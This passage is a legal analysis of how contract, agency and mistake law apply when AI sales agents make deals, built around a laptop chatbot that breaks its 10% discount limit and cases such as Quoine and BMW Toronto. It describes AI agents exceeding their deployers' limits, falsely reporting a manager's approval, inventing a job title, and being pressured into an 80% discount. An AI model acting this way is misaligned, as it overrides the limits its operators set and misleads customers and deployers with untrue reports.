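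The Parliament of Mauritius' *Electronic Transactions (Amendment) Act 2026* replaces the term "electronic agent" with "automated message system". It prevents courts from rejecting a contract solely because no human reviewed what the system did, and it lets a person withdraw an input error under conditions much like UETA's. But it contains nothing like Article 7 or Article 8, so a Mauritian court would still have to find its own reason to hold the laptop shop to $840. The Act takes effect only on dates the government sets by proclamation.

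It does have one rule about the first steps of a sale. A proposal that a seller makes to the public online is only an invitation to make offers, unless the seller clearly indicates an intention to be bound. That rule would cover the $1,200 price on the product page, but not the $840 that the agent quoted to one customer in a private chat.

More enactments may come through the Commonwealth, whose member states often share legal traditions. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes a new template meant to help those states adopt UNCITRAL's more recent model laws, including the one on automated contracting.

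### Three meanings of "unexpected"

The European Law Institute (ELI), which drafts model rules for legislators, is working with UNCITRAL on terms that businesses could put in their own contracts until legislation is in place. The two lawyers leading the project, Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), expect legislation to take time. Their text, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)*, is a working draft dated May 28, 2026, and ELI's governing bodies have not approved it.

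They did not agree on what "unexpected outcome" means. The broadest reading covers any malfunction, outside interference or error, while the narrowest covers only surprises that come from a system's capacity to learn and not from any defect. The draft offers the parties three definitions. To see the difference, suppose the laptop buyer is a company with a standing supply agreement with the shop.

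- Option A uses the limits in the contract. The $840 price is unexpected if the agreement itself caps discounts at 10%. If the agreement doesn't mention discounts, the shop probably can't use this definition.
- Option B asks what the parties could reasonably expect, given the kind of system and its purpose. This one could go either way, since a buyer may reasonably expect an agent that negotiates to give discounts, and both companies may know that such agents make errors.
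- Option C uses the settings or objectives that the system's user chose in accordance with the contract. The shop set a 10% limit, so as long as the agreement allowed that setting, the $840 price is unexpected.

The choice matters because, under most versions of the draft's attribution term, the deployer can refuse to be bound by an unexpected outcome. Unlike Article 8, these versions don't take into account what the buyer knew. Under Option C, the shop's hidden instruction could defeat a deal that the buyer reasonably thought was final. Zehmer's whisper to his wife would have defeated the sale if Lucy had signed a similar term beforehand.

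Option C would also change the shop's incentives. Under the draft, each party promises that its system's settings match the contract, so the shop still has to set the 10% limit correctly. But if the model fails to follow a correct setting, the buyer loses the bargain and the shop loses very little. The shop therefore has a reason to configure its agent well, but much less reason to pay for a model that follows its settings.

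The deployer's options also depend on which of the draft's variations on notice applies. In one, the deployer must promptly reject the unexpected deal or remain bound, so the manager who finds the $840 order the next morning should write to the buyer that day. In another, the deployer may reject or accept the deal, which lets the shop cancel errors that cost it money and keep those that favor it. In a milder version, the deployer only raises its objection, and the two companies then review the action and may agree to release the deployer.

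These terms are for contracts between businesses. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner think some could later suit consumer contracts, but only with changes to reflect the law on unfair terms. The original laptop customer is a consumer, so the shop couldn't use Option C on its website unchanged.

### When the consumer is the deployer

Consumers now also use AI agents to find and pay for products. The consumer is then the deployer, and the company that supplies the shopping assistant is the developer. Stern and Greenwood imagine an assistant that buys 100 self-heating mugs when its user wanted one. If the merchant's checkout is automated, section 14 of UETA allows the two systems to form a contract that no human has seen, and the consumer may owe for all 100.

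Stern and Greenwood read section 10(2) as letting customers reverse a mistaken purchase if their assistant gave them no way to prevent or correct the error. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* takes a similar view, and both advise developers to have users confirm each purchase before it becomes final.

The advice is good, but the reading is broader than the statute. Section 10(2) covers an error that an individual makes while dealing with *another person's* electronic agent. The consumer here made no error, and the assistant that did was acting for the consumer. In their comment, the commissioners classed an electronic agent's mistakes as system errors. This rules out the best argument for the broader reading, which is that section 9 treats an electronic agent's acts as its user's own and so makes the assistant's error the consumer's. Even a court that accepted that argument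 would then ask whether the *merchant's* system had offered a chance to correct the order. Most checkouts offer one, and the assistant would have clicked through without using it.

The consumer has a better claim under section 10(2) if they typed "100" themselves while instructing the assistant, provided the assistant counts as the developer's electronic agent. But they would have that claim against the developer, and it's unclear how it would undo a sale by a separate merchant. So a consumer whose assistant made the error, like the laptop shop, must rely mostly on the law of mistake.

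The Model Law also treats the two deployers alike. Article 7 probably attributes the purchase to the consumer, who put the assistant to use and gets the mugs, although the developer's control over the assistant's settings is a reason to attribute it to the developer instead. Article 8 could then help the consumer if the merchant should have realized that a private household didn't want 100 mugs. Stern and Greenwood have a subtler example, in which an assistant books a hotel in Paris, France, for someone attending a conference in Paris, Texas. The hotel would ordinarily have no reason to suspect a mistake, but it might if the assistant had added a note that the guest was coming for the conference in Texas.

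Binding a consumer creates a different incentive from binding a shop. A shop can test its agent, rewrite its instructions or add a price check, while a consumer can set a spending limit, if the product has one, or stop using the assistant. The developer can do far more, and the Future of Privacy Forum reports that developers already use confirmation prompts, alerts and limits on purchase size. It presents section 10(2) as a legal reason for these features. If the narrower reading is right, that reason is weaker than developers have been told, and the pressure on them has to come from their contracts with users, consumer law or fear of losing customers.

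UNCITRAL left the relationship between a system's user and its supplier out of its Model Law. ELI addressed that relationship in its *Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts*, which it adopted in 2025 as a model for legislation. According to Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, those rules cover both the contract under which a consumer gets a digital assistant and the effects of using the assistant to make other contracts. A legislature that used them could address the consumer's debt to the mug seller and the consumer's claim against the developer in one statute.

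## Apparent authority: promises the agent was not allowed to make

Even if a court treats the $840 offer as the shop's act, the shop can argue that it never allowed a price below $1,080. An employer can make the same argument about a human clerk, but it fails if the clerk had apparent authority.

Section 2.03 of the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency defines apparent authority as a power to affect a principal's legal relations with third parties. An "agent or other actor" has this power when the third party reasonably believes that the actor has authority to act for the principal and that belief is "traceable to the principal's manifestations". The customer therefore has to show that the shop made a manifestation, that the customer reasonably believed the agent had authority, and that this belief is traceable to the manifestation.

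### Manifestation, belief and link

A manifestation is anything the principal says or does that conveys to others that someone may act for it. Barnes (2021) quotes an 1891 article by the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr., who wrote that when a principal employs an agent, the public naturally assumes that the agent has certain powers. The laptop shop put the agent on its own website, let it discuss prices, and connected it to a checkout that charged whatever price the agent quoted. The checkout is probably the customer's best evidence, because an ordinary buyer would take a payment page showing $840 as the shop's confirmation. The 10% instruction doesn't count against the customer because the customer couldn't see it.

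The customer must believe that the agent has authority, and the belief must be reasonable. A customer who had heard about the 10% limit from a friend on the staff would not meet this test. But customers don't ordinarily have to investigate. *Tackling fraud* (2026), an article about banks that pay out on a dishonest agent's instructions, reports a recent English Court of Appeal ruling that a third party needs to make inquiries only if it has reason to believe that the agent lacks authority. A 30% discount on a laptop would hardly give a customer reason to believe that.

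In 2019 the Privy Council, a court in London that hears final appeals from some Commonwealth countries and territories, decided a case from Bermuda about a director who had agreed to a sale of shares. According to Corporate Law and Governance's *UK* (2019), a blog summary of the case, the director had no apparent authority, partly because the other side had not relied on any representation by the company. Similarly, a customer who thinks the chat agent can give 30% off only because a stranger on a forum said so is not relying on any representation by the shop.

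Federal courts in the western United States use a model jury instruction, the Ninth Circuit's *4.6 Apparent Agency*, under which apparent agency "can never arise solely from the acts of the alleged agent". It also requires the plaintiff to have relied on the principal's conduct to their detriment, which § 2.03 does not. The difference could matter to a laptop customer who got the $840 back and lost only the bargain. Under § 2.03 that customer still has a contract to enforce, but a court following the instruction would have to decide whether the purchase itself was a detriment.

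### Actual authority, ratification and estoppel

Actual authority depends on the agent's own reasonable belief, and software has no beliefs in the relevant sense. A court would need a substitute, probably what a sensible clerk would have understood from the same instructions.

The 10% limit leaves little doubt about the agent's actual authority, but vaguer instructions could give the agent more authority than the shop intended. Desai and Riedl imagine an employer who tells an assistant to get an urgent document to a city 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant picks a $150 courier over services costing $100 and $75. That choice probably falls within the assistant's implied authority, a form of actual authority, because the employer gave a goal and a deadline but no method. Desai and Riedl add that a principal who grants wide discretion may regret it, but the agent's reasonable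 acts are still binding. A shop that tells its chat agent to "do what it takes to close the sale" may have actually authorized the $840 price, in which case the customer doesn't need to rely on apparent authority.

A principal ratifies a deal its agent had no authority to make if it later accepts the deal knowing the relevant facts. If the manager sees the $840 order, understands how it came about and ships the laptop anyway, the shop has ratified the sale and can't demand the missing $240. If an automated warehouse ships the laptop overnight, the case for ratification is much weaker because nobody at the shop knew about the price.

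Under § 2.05, a person who made no manifestation may still be liable by estoppel if they intentionally or carelessly caused the false belief, or knew about it and didn't take reasonable steps to correct it. Suppose a stranger sets up a fake sales chatbot in the shop's name, and the shop learns that people are ordering through it but posts no warning. The shop never presented the bot as its own, but it may be liable to a buyer who justifiably relied on the bot and suffered a loss as a result. English judges, by contrast, treat apparent authority itself as a kind of estoppel.

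Apparent authority can also outlast actual authority. Under § 3.11, it ends only when the third party can no longer reasonably believe that the agent has actual authority. If the shop allows 30% discounts during a weekend promotion and rewrites the instruction on Monday, the agent loses its permission at once. But a customer who bought a laptop at 30% off on Sunday and returns for another on Tuesday may not know about the change. Because deployers can rewrite instructions in seconds, customers could often be unaware that an agent has lost its permission.

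### The chartering manager who approved himself

The best-known English case on agents who vouch for their own authority is the House of Lords' *Armagas Ltd v Mundogas (The Ocean Frost)* (1986). Mundogas, a gas-trading and shipping company, wanted to sell a ship. Two Danish shipowners would buy it only if Mundogas hired it back from them for three years. Magelssen, Mundogas's chartering manager and vice-president for transportation, had authority to agree to the sale but not to the three-year charter, and he knew he would never get it. He conspired with a broker, who offered him "a piece of the ship". The broker told the buyers that Magelssen had obtained special approval, and Magelssen signed the three-year charter at a minimum of $350,000 a month. Mundogas knew only of a separate one-year charter. When the market fell and Mundogas returned the ship after a year, the buyers' company, Armagas,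 sued on the three-year charter.

The buyers knew that a manager in Magelssen's position could not ordinarily agree to such a charter. The trial judge still held Mundogas to it, reasoning that Magelssen had apparent authority to *tell* the buyers that Mundogas had approved. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision, and the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, agreed. Lord Keith wrote that Armagas could not rely on any representation by Magelssen and needed one from Mundogas's responsible management. He adopted the argument of Robert Goff, one of the appeal judges, that it would be very strange if a principal was not bound when its agent falsely said "I have authority", but was bound when the agent falsely said "I went back and got authority".

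Lord Keith also described the usual ways a firm's conduct creates apparent authority. The firm may put someone in a position that outsiders generally regard as carrying the power to make such deals. Or it may repeatedly honor the agent's deals with a particular customer, who then has reason to expect it to honor the next one. Armagas could rely on neither. Magelssen had signed two earlier charters beyond his usual authority, with Mundogas's approval, but the buyers hadn't known about them.

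Repeated dealings create a problem for deployers who honor their agents' mistakes. The chief executive whom Desai and Riedl describe honored prices his software had misquoted, which was decent and probably good for business. But if he did this several times for the same customer, he would give that customer grounds to believe that the software was authorized to set prices. New customers who didn't know about those earlier deals could not rely on them.

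### When reporting approvals is the agent's job

Seven years later, the English Court of Appeal held a bank to an approval that its head office had never given. Magrath (1993), in *Law Report*, recounts that First Energy was seeking finance from Hungarian International Bank, whose representative had no actual or apparent authority to grant it. He sent a letter indicating that head office had approved the facility, and First Energy accepted. The judges found a contract because the representative had apparent authority to communicate head office's decision. Lord Justice Steyn said that contract law should protect the reasonable expectations of honest people, and that a ruling for the bank would ignore how banks and their business customers negotiate.

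This looks like the result Robert Goff had called strange, and lawyers doubted it for years. IndiaCorpLaw's *Ostensible Authority and Estoppel* (2012) quotes Lord Justice Evans's answer that an agent's authority to communicate decisions need not match its authority to make them. The Privy Council supported him in *Kelly v Fraser* (2012), a dispute about the pension of an insurance company's chief executive. *The Apparent Authority of the Unauthorised Agent* (2014), a note on that decision, calls it an unequivocal endorsement of the First Energy ruling.

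The two rulings are compatible if the authority to report comes from the firm. Bank customers normally learn head office's decisions from the person handling their account, because the bank has organized its business that way. By giving someone that job, the bank represents that customers can rely on what he reports. Mundogas had given the Danish buyers no comparable reason to trust what Magelssen told them about an exceptional deal.

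Lord Keith discussed a Canadian case that falls between them. In *Berryere v. Fireman's Fund* (1965), an insurance agent told a driver with a previous accident that the insurer would have to approve his application. The agent later told him, wrongly, that it had, and issued a temporary cover note. The driver then had another accident, and a majority of the Manitoba Court of Appeal held the insurer to the policy. The insurer had given the agent cover notes and broad powers to issue them, and Lord Keith accepted that the decision might be right on those facts. A chat agent that can create a working discount code or set the price at checkout has something similar to those cover notes.

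### "I have checked, and this is approved"

Suppose the laptop agent doesn't offer $840 immediately. It replies "let me check with the manager", pauses, and then writes "I have checked, and this is approved". No manager saw the question, and the agent may have had no way to reach one.

If a sales agent says "Let me check" before agreeing to a discount, the customer's position may be weaker. Until then, the customer could reasonably assume that the agent was able to set the price. Now the customer knows that the agent needs approval for this discount and depends on the agent's report that approval was given, as the parties did in *Armagas* and *First Energy*.

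*First Energy* is the better comparison if the shop uses the agent to tell customers what it has decided. Many customer service systems do this when they report that a return has gone through or a claim has failed. If such an agent says the shop has approved a refund, the customer is relying on the role the shop gave it. *Armagas* is closer if the customer asks for something exceptional and has only the agent's word that anyone agreed. Lord Keith held in that case that the difficulty of getting confirmation from Mundogas was irrelevant. Similarly, the lack of any way to reach a human through the chat window helps the customer only as evidence that the shop had given the agent the job of reporting its decisions.

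The $840 discount is less routine than a refund, so the agent's claim that it was approved adds little by itself. But once the shop's own payment page accepts $840, the customer is no longer relying only on that made-up claim.

### If software cannot be an agent

A more basic objection comes from the Restatement's commentary, which classes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, so a program can be neither a principal nor an agent. Kleinberger (2011) takes the same position in a textbook, even for a program that serves as an intermediary. If the laptop agent isn't an agent in law, the shop could argue that the program had no authority, apparent or otherwise.

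This argument is risky for the shop, because under the tool theory it would have little besides the law of mistake to get it out of a bad deal. Section 2.03 is also somewhat broader than the objection assumes, because it covers an "agent or other actor". But "other actor" probably refers to people who aren't properly agents, so a judge who applied it to software would be extending the rule by analogy.

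Supporters of the extension argue that the relevant conduct is the firm's decision to deploy the system. Hinojosa, in *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, points to the firm's branding and the chatbot's official customer service role, and concludes that existing doctrine covers chatbots without making them legal persons. In her view, a firm that could disown its chatbot's promises would have a reason to deploy poor systems. Dalley offers a more general justification in *A Theory of Agency Law*, where she sees agency law as keeping principals from escaping the consequences of choosing to use agents. A commentator in Communications of the ACM would go further and treat sophisticated programs as legal agents, to protect both their users and the people who deal with them, but the laptop customer's case doesn't require that.

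Desai and Riedl oppose applying agency law directly to software. They object that software cannot consent and that the law disciplines agents through penalties that do not deter a program. They would instead treat agency law as a list of problems for engineers to solve, partly through the interfaces that connect an agent to other systems. An interface could show the third party who the principal is and how far the agent's authority extends, whereas the law mostly relies on human agents to behave well. In an earlier paper, *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025), they also warned against treating AI systems as equivalent to human agents.

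*Agents Aren't Agents* (2026) adds that the comparison may mislead consumers into thinking that an AI agent owes them loyalty. In one example, a traveler asks Alaska Airlines' AI agent to find a flight for under $300. The traveler may feel that the agent is working for them, but the traveler is at best a third party dealing with the airline. Kolt, by contrast, uses agency law to identify the problems that AI agents raise, including how much discretion they have and whose interests they serve.

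Most of these objections concern the relationship between principal and agent. They are good reasons to doubt that software will be loyal or that the threat of a lawsuit will make it behave. They are much weaker against apparent authority, which protects the third party. Desai and Riedl themselves explain that this protection exists because third parties could never rely on agents if principals could keep the profitable contracts and disown the rest. Principals would then lose most of the benefit of having agents. The same is true if the shop replaces its clerk with a program.

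A harder problem is that judges will have to decide what customers may reasonably believe about AI agents before customers have settled expectations of them. People know roughly what a shop clerk or a bank manager may do because they have dealt with many of them. They can also infer that a clerk probably has permission to offer a price, because she would risk losing her job if she gave away $240 without it. An AI agent doesn't face that risk, so its offer is weaker evidence that the firm allowed the price.

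### BMW Toronto

In June 2026 the Canadian broadcaster CBC reported a dispute over such a promise. Zack Giacomelli wanted to sell his 2021 BMW X3 back to the dealership BMW Toronto. After he inquired on its website, he received texts from "Quinn from BMW Toronto", according to *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* (Hughes, 2026). Quinn offered C$27,162.79, exactly what Giacomelli still owed on his car loan, and suggested that they "lock in today at 3:30".

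A human employee then called to withdraw the offer, saying that Quinn was a chatbot and had made an error. The offer was roughly 36% higher than the dealership's valuation of the car, which was about C$20,000. Carscoops' *He Thought He Beat A BMW Salesman On Price* (2026) reports that Quinn had never identified itself as AI. The dealership reinstated the offer after CBC contacted it, and Giacomelli accepted immediately.

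Giacomelli would have had a good argument on apparent authority. The dealership used Quinn to answer people who wanted to sell their cars, and Quinn wrote under a human name and the dealership's name. Giacomelli asked about a sale and received a precise price and an appointment. A private seller may not know the trade value of a used car, and a dealer might have reasons to clear a customer's loan. But the price exactly matched his loan balance, which might have made a cautious seller wonder where it came from.

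It is less clear whether there was a contract. Carscoops describes an agreed deal and mentions no counter-offer. But The Autopian's *BMW Dealership Honors Terrible Deal Made By Its AI Chatbot* reports that Giacomelli asked for C$28,000 and that Quinn replied that this "sounds reasonable". The Drive's *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay $5,000 Extra for Used X3* also mentions a slightly higher counter-offer. Under ordinary contract rules, a counter-offer rejects the offer it answers. If the reports are right, Giacomelli's best claim was for C$28,000, and only if "sounds reasonable" amounted to acceptance. Otherwise he may have had no contract. A lawyer consulted by CBC thought it reasonable to believe that there was a deal, because the chatbot had arranged a meeting to complete it. The dealership could have replied that it would not commit itself until that meeting.

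It is also unclear whether Quinn exceeded its authority. The sales manager told CBC that, after an employee's miscommunication, the chatbot had mistaken the loan balance for the price the dealership would pay. Todd Phillips, the editor of the trade magazine Canadian Auto Dealer, writes in its article *It's okay to stub your toe* (2026) that the dealership had apparently allowed the system to communicate a firm offer without an adequate human check. If so, Quinn had permission to make offers but got the number wrong, and the dealership could have escaped the deal only under the law of mistake.

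No court ruled on the dispute, and despite The Drive's headline, nobody legally forced the dealership to pay. It relented after a journalist called, and afterwards stopped letting the chatbot present buyback offers. The episode is evidence that publicity can make a deployer bear the cost of an error, but it doesn't show what a judge would have decided.

### Where the customer's belief stops being reasonable

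Giacomelli thought he was texting a person. Suppose the laptop shop's customer thinks so too, because the shop calls its agent "Sam from the sales team" and adds a photograph. The customer can then rely on everything people ordinarily assume about sales staff, including that they fear being fired. If the shop labels the agent "AI assistant", the customer can no longer rely on those assumptions and has slightly less reason to believe the agent is authorized to make its offer. That belief is probably still reasonable for a 30% discount, since the shop chose to let the assistant negotiate. Presenting the agent as a person therefore increases the shop's legal exposure.

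An agent's job title also affects its apparent authority. In an English appeal summarized in Mondaq's *Court of Appeal finds PSP liable for deceitful representations made by agent*, an agent used the company's email address and signed himself "Head of Global Markets". The company's directors were copied on the emails and didn't object, which helped establish his apparent authority. Similarly, a large discount from a laptop shop's chat window is easier to believe if the window is labeled "Sales manager", while even a 15% discount is doubtful if the label is "Order tracking".

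However, the title has to come from the shop. If a customer asks the order-tracking agent who it is and the model invents the answer "regional sales director", the agent is vouching for itself, as Magelssen did. The customer may not be able to tell an invented title from one the shop wrote into the instructions. A court could check the shop's records to find out where the title came from, but by then the customer would already have relied on it.

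These distinctions give the shop an incentive to change what customers see, because doing so can reduce its legal exposure even if the model breaks its instructions just as often as before. The shop's hidden 10% limit gives it almost no protection in court, but a modest title for the agent in the chat window might defeat the same claim. A visible notice about who may approve discounts could have a similar effect.

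If a discount is large enough, a customer can't reasonably believe the agent was allowed to offer it, whatever the agent's title. Half price is believable on last year's model during a clearance sale, but much less so on a new one. Hinojosa recounts a social media post about a small British business whose chatbot gave a customer 80% off. The customer had reportedly spent an hour persuading it to create a discount and keep increasing it. The checkout rejected the code, so the customer paid a deposit on an order worth thousands of pounds and typed the code into the comments. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit.

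If that account is accurate, the customer had little reason to believe that the business had agreed. An hour of pressure suggests that the customer knew the discount was not normal, and the rejected code was a clear sign from the business itself that it had not agreed. The laptop customer, by contrast, asked one question, and the shop's checkout accepted the price. The customer promised 80% off might also lose on a separate argument under the law of mistake, because the price was too good to be true.

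The kind of promise can matter more than its value. A customer would expect a sales agent to be able to include a $60 case or free delivery, but should be more doubtful if the agent offers a ten-year warranty, interest-free credit, or compensation for an unrelated complaint, because shops don't usually leave those decisions to whoever is selling laptops. In *Armagas*, Lord Keith treated the sale of a ship combined with a three-year charter as wholly different in character from an ordinary sale, even though Magelssen had authority for the sale. If the agent sells the laptop at the full list price of $1,200 but promises that the shop will buy it back for $1,000 in three years, the customer may be unable to enforce the buyback.

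## Mistake: when the firm can escape the bargain

Suppose a court has found that the $840 offer was the shop's own and that the agent had apparent authority to make it. The shop can still try to undo the sale by proving a unilateral mistake. Courts are wary of this argument because people couldn't rely on contracts if anyone could escape one by claiming to have misunderstood it, so they ask what the customer knew about the error. American courts may also consider how harsh the sale would be on the shop and whether the shop had accepted the risk of a mistake.

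### The American test

American courts usually start from sections 153 and 154 of the American Law Institute's *American Restatement 2nd of the Law of Contracts*. Under section 153, a party may cancel a contract because of its own mistake if it meets four conditions:

1. The mistake concerned a basic assumption on which the party made the contract.
2. The mistake makes the exchange materially worse for that party.
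3. The party does not bear the risk of the mistake under section 154.
4. Either enforcing the contract would be unconscionable (roughly, grossly unfair), or the other party had reason to know of the mistake or caused it through their own fault.

Under Section 154, a party bears the risk of a mistake if the contract allocates that risk to it, or if it knew that it had only limited knowledge of the relevant facts but treated that knowledge as sufficient. A court may also assign the risk to a party if it decides that doing so is reasonable.

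The laptop shop assumed that its agent would not sell below $1,080, and the error cost it $240. The customer had no reason to know of the error and did nothing to cause it. The shop therefore has to show that enforcing the sale would be unconscionable and that it had not taken the risk of the error.

### Terms and assumptions in English and Singapore law

English law is stricter. In *Smith v Hughes* (1871), a racehorse trainer agreed to buy oats from a farmer, then refused them because they were new and he wanted old ones. The Singapore Court of Appeal explained the English judges' distinction in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). If the farmer knew only that the trainer thought the oats were old, the trainer was still bound, because his mistake was about the goods. If the farmer knew that the trainer thought he was being *promised* old oats, there was no contract, because the mistake was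 about a term of the contract.

The distinction can protect people who behave badly. In *Statoil v Louis Dreyfus* (2008), an employee settled a claim over a shipping delay using a date for the end of unloading that was wrong by eleven days. The other side noticed the error and kept quiet. The English High Court enforced the settlement because the date was only a reason for agreeing to it.

The laptop shop's error qualifies because price is a term of the contract, but the customer must also have known about the error. In *Hartog v Colin & Shields* (1939), sellers of hare skins quoted a price per pound when they meant per piece. The buyers couldn't hold them to it, because skins were priced by the piece both in the trade and in the parties' earlier negotiations. The law firm Browne Jacobson applies the same rule to AI agents in *The impact of agentic AI on English contract law*, concluding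 that a unilateral mistake would typically not void a contract unless the other party knew of it.

Singapore law gives the firm two routes out of the contract. If the customer actually knew of a mistake about a fundamental term, the contract is void, meaning it never existed. Deliberately ignoring the obvious counts as knowledge. If the customer didn't know but should have, a court can still set the contract aside under equity, a more flexible body of rules concerned with fairness, but only if the customer also behaved unconscionably. The contract is then voidable, so it stands until a court sets it aside. The difference matters if the customer has already resold the laptop, because a court can protect an innocent second buyer only if the first contract was voidable. English courts probably don't recognize the second route.

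### Printers for S$66

On January 8, 2003, an employee of a company related to the online seller Digilandmall accidentally changed the price of a Hewlett Packard laser printer on Digilandmall's website from S$3,854 to S$66 while working on a training template. Nobody at the company noticed until a prospective customer asked about the price on the morning of January 13. By then, 784 people had ordered 4,086 printers. Filling every order would have brought in about S$15.5 million less than selling the printers at list price.

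Digilandmall refused to deliver, and six buyers sued. They had ordered 1,606 printers between them, according to *Unilateral Mistake at Common Law and in Equity* (2005). In *Chwee Kin Keong and Others v Digilandmall.com Pte Ltd* (2005), the Singapore Court of Appeal agreed with the trial judge that the contracts were void because the buyers had known of the mistake. A friend had messaged the first buyer that he thought someone had posted the wrong price, and the buyer worried that the company had already noticed. The buyer later emailed 54 friends and business associates that he didn't know whether the price was an error, adding, "No harm trying right?" Another buyer ordered 760 printers after checking that they normally cost about US$2,000.

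The website had automatically recorded each order as successful, and both sides accepted that this would ordinarily make a contract, so automation did not change the test. The judges asked what the buyers knew, and said that a buyer who fails to ask about a mistake counts as knowing of it only if they had a "real reason" to suspect it. A 98% discount is a real reason, but a 30% discount from an agent that negotiates prices is not, so the $840 sale would stand in Singapore and probably in England.

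### The misprinted Jaguar

The shop has a better chance in California. In April 1997, a newspaper ad listed a used 1995 Jaguar at a Lexus dealership for $25,995. The dealership had meant to advertise a 1994 model at that price and wanted $37,995 for the 1995 car. Brian Donovan, who had seen similar Jaguars elsewhere for $8,000 to $10,000 more, test-drove the car and offered the advertised price. The dealership refused, apologized and offered to pay for his fuel and time.

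In *Donovan v. RRL Corp* (2001), the California Supreme Court held that the advertisement was an offer and that Donovan had accepted it, but let the dealership out of the contract. Donovan hadn't known about the mistake, so the dealership had to show that enforcement would be unconscionable. The court found that it would be, because the price was 32% too low and the dealership would have lost more than $9,000 of the $35,000 it had paid for the car, while Donovan would have received a $12,000 windfall.

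The dealership's failure to check the final proof did not prevent relief. The court read the Restatement as allowing relief despite ordinary carelessness, but not when a party fails to act in good faith and deal fairly. The judges noted that the dealership's staff regularly reviewed proofs and warned customers about errors they knew of. The court saw no sign of "deliberate indifference regarding errors in advertisements".

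The laptop shop's $840 price is 30% below the list price and 22% below the lowest price it allowed. Those percentages are close enough to Donovan's to give the shop a serious argument, especially since the California Supreme Court had earlier released a builder from a bid that was only 7% too low. But the sums are much smaller. If the shop paid $900 for the laptop, it loses $60, which is hard to call unconscionable. Donovan is also an unreliable guide to how large the loss must be. Two judges dissented, partly because the parties had never argued about unconscionability and so had no reason to present evidence of how much the sale would hurt the dealership.

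The court also relied on an older distinction between errors of judgment, where the firm meant to make the deal, and clerical errors, where it did not. An AI agent's error could be either. If the shop had told the agent to use its discretion to close sales, $840 would look like poor judgment, and the shop would probably have to honor it. But the agent broke a fixed limit, so the shop can say it never intended the deal.

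### Ether at 250 times the market rate

In Donovan's case and the printer case, the only automation was a website that recorded orders. The Singapore judges in *Quoine* had to decide what counts as a mistake when programs make the contract for both sides.

Quoine ran an exchange for cryptocurrencies, including bitcoin and ether. On April 13, 2017, it changed some passwords but failed to update the program that placed most of the buy and sell orders. The program lost access to outside prices and stopped placing new orders between ether and bitcoin, and over the next six days the old orders ran down. On April 19, Quoine's system used the few remaining orders to calculate that two customers could no longer cover the ether they had borrowed. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

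The best price available came from B2C2, a trading firm whose program normally set its prices from other orders on the exchange. The firm's director, Maxime Boonen, had programmed a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether so that the program could keep running when there were too few orders. The market rate was about 0.04. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin. At the market rate, it would have received about 12.

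Quoine canceled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Under Quoine's own terms, a filled order was "irreversible". Quoine pointed to a notice on its website warning that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the notice was not part of the contract because Quoine had not done enough to bring it to users' attention. Quoine's remaining argument was that the two customers had bought the ether by mistake. The judges assumed, without deciding, that Quoine could rely on its customers' mistake.

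Four of the five judges rejected this argument, first because the customers had made the wrong kind of mistake. They had believed they would never trade at prices far from the market. The majority saw this as a mistaken assumption that the exchange would work properly, similar to the mistake about the date in the shipping settlement. Neither side was wrong about the terms, because both programs had set the price exactly as designed.

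The majority then considered whether B2C2 had known of the mistake. Nobody at B2C2 learned of the trades until the next morning. If a court looked only for a human who knew of the error when the contract was made, a firm that traded through software could never lose. The majority looked instead to the programmer, Boonen. B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output, so its behavior reflected his choices. The majority asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would accept the fallback price, and whether he meant to take advantage of that.

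The majority considered what the programmer knew from the time of programming until the contract was formed, because a programmer may learn of a mistake later and leave the program running to profit from it. But there was no evidence that Boonen had known of any such mistake. The trial judge had accepted that he chose the price mainly to keep the program running and protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and that he thought trades at that price unlikely. Quoine therefore lost on contract, though it defeated a separate claim that it had held the bitcoin on trust for B2C2.

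Lord Mance dissented. He agreed that nobody had made a mistake about a term, but he would have set the trades aside in equity. He asked whether any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have seen at once that the trades came from a fundamental error. Boonen plainly had, since he emailed Quoine at 6:15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". The majority gave the email little weight because he wrote it after the contracts were made, but Lord Mance considered it the best evidence in the case. Quoine's carelessness didn't change his mind, because B2C2 could return the bitcoin without harm to itself or anyone else.

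The majority has the better argument about professional traders, who had chosen a system with no human check and terms that made trades final. But Lord Mance's test is easier to apply to software whose output nobody foresaw.

### When nobody programmed the output

The majority's reasoning depends on the program being deterministic. Hoffman, in *Cross-Examining Agentic Commercial Agents*, calls the case relatively easy because anyone can reconstruct what a deterministic program would do. The trial judge expected the law to develop for an artificial intelligence that could be said to have "a mind of its own". A language model may give different answers to the same question, and nobody at the shop or the developer chose $840.

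This is less of a problem for the laptop case than it might seem, because the court looks at what the party who was not mistaken knew. In *Quoine* that party had traded through software, but here it is a human customer, whose knowledge a court can assess in the ordinary way.

The shop's own mistake is harder to describe, because no employee had any belief about this sale. The shop wrongly believed that the agent would obey the 10% limit, and a Singapore court might call that an assumption about how the system would work. The common-law defense would then fail even against a customer who knew that something had gone wrong. The shop's best reply is that the trading programs did what their programmers told them to and its agent didn't. That makes the $840 price more like the S$66 that an employee accidentally put on a website. American law mostly avoids the problem, because section 153 covers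 mistaken assumptions if they are basic.

Now suppose the customer also uses an AI agent, and it buys a laptop for $12 while the customer is asleep. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* uses the term "Knowledge Issue" for the question of whose state of mind counts when the party who made no mistake contracts through such a system, with no human involved. The agent's developer has probably never thought about this shop's prices. A court that considered only what the developer knew would find no knowledge of the mistake, and the customer would keep the laptop at that price.

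Dhanoa (2021), in *Making Mistakes with Machines*, objects to the programmer test because when a firm buys a program off the shelf, its programmer may know nothing about the deals it will make. Dhanoa would also ask what the contracting party knew and why it chose that program. This would cover a buyer who picked an assistant because it looks for pricing errors. The majority in Singapore left some room for this approach, since they also referred to the knowledge of "the person running the algorithm". But neither version covers someone who only asked an assistant for a cheap laptop.

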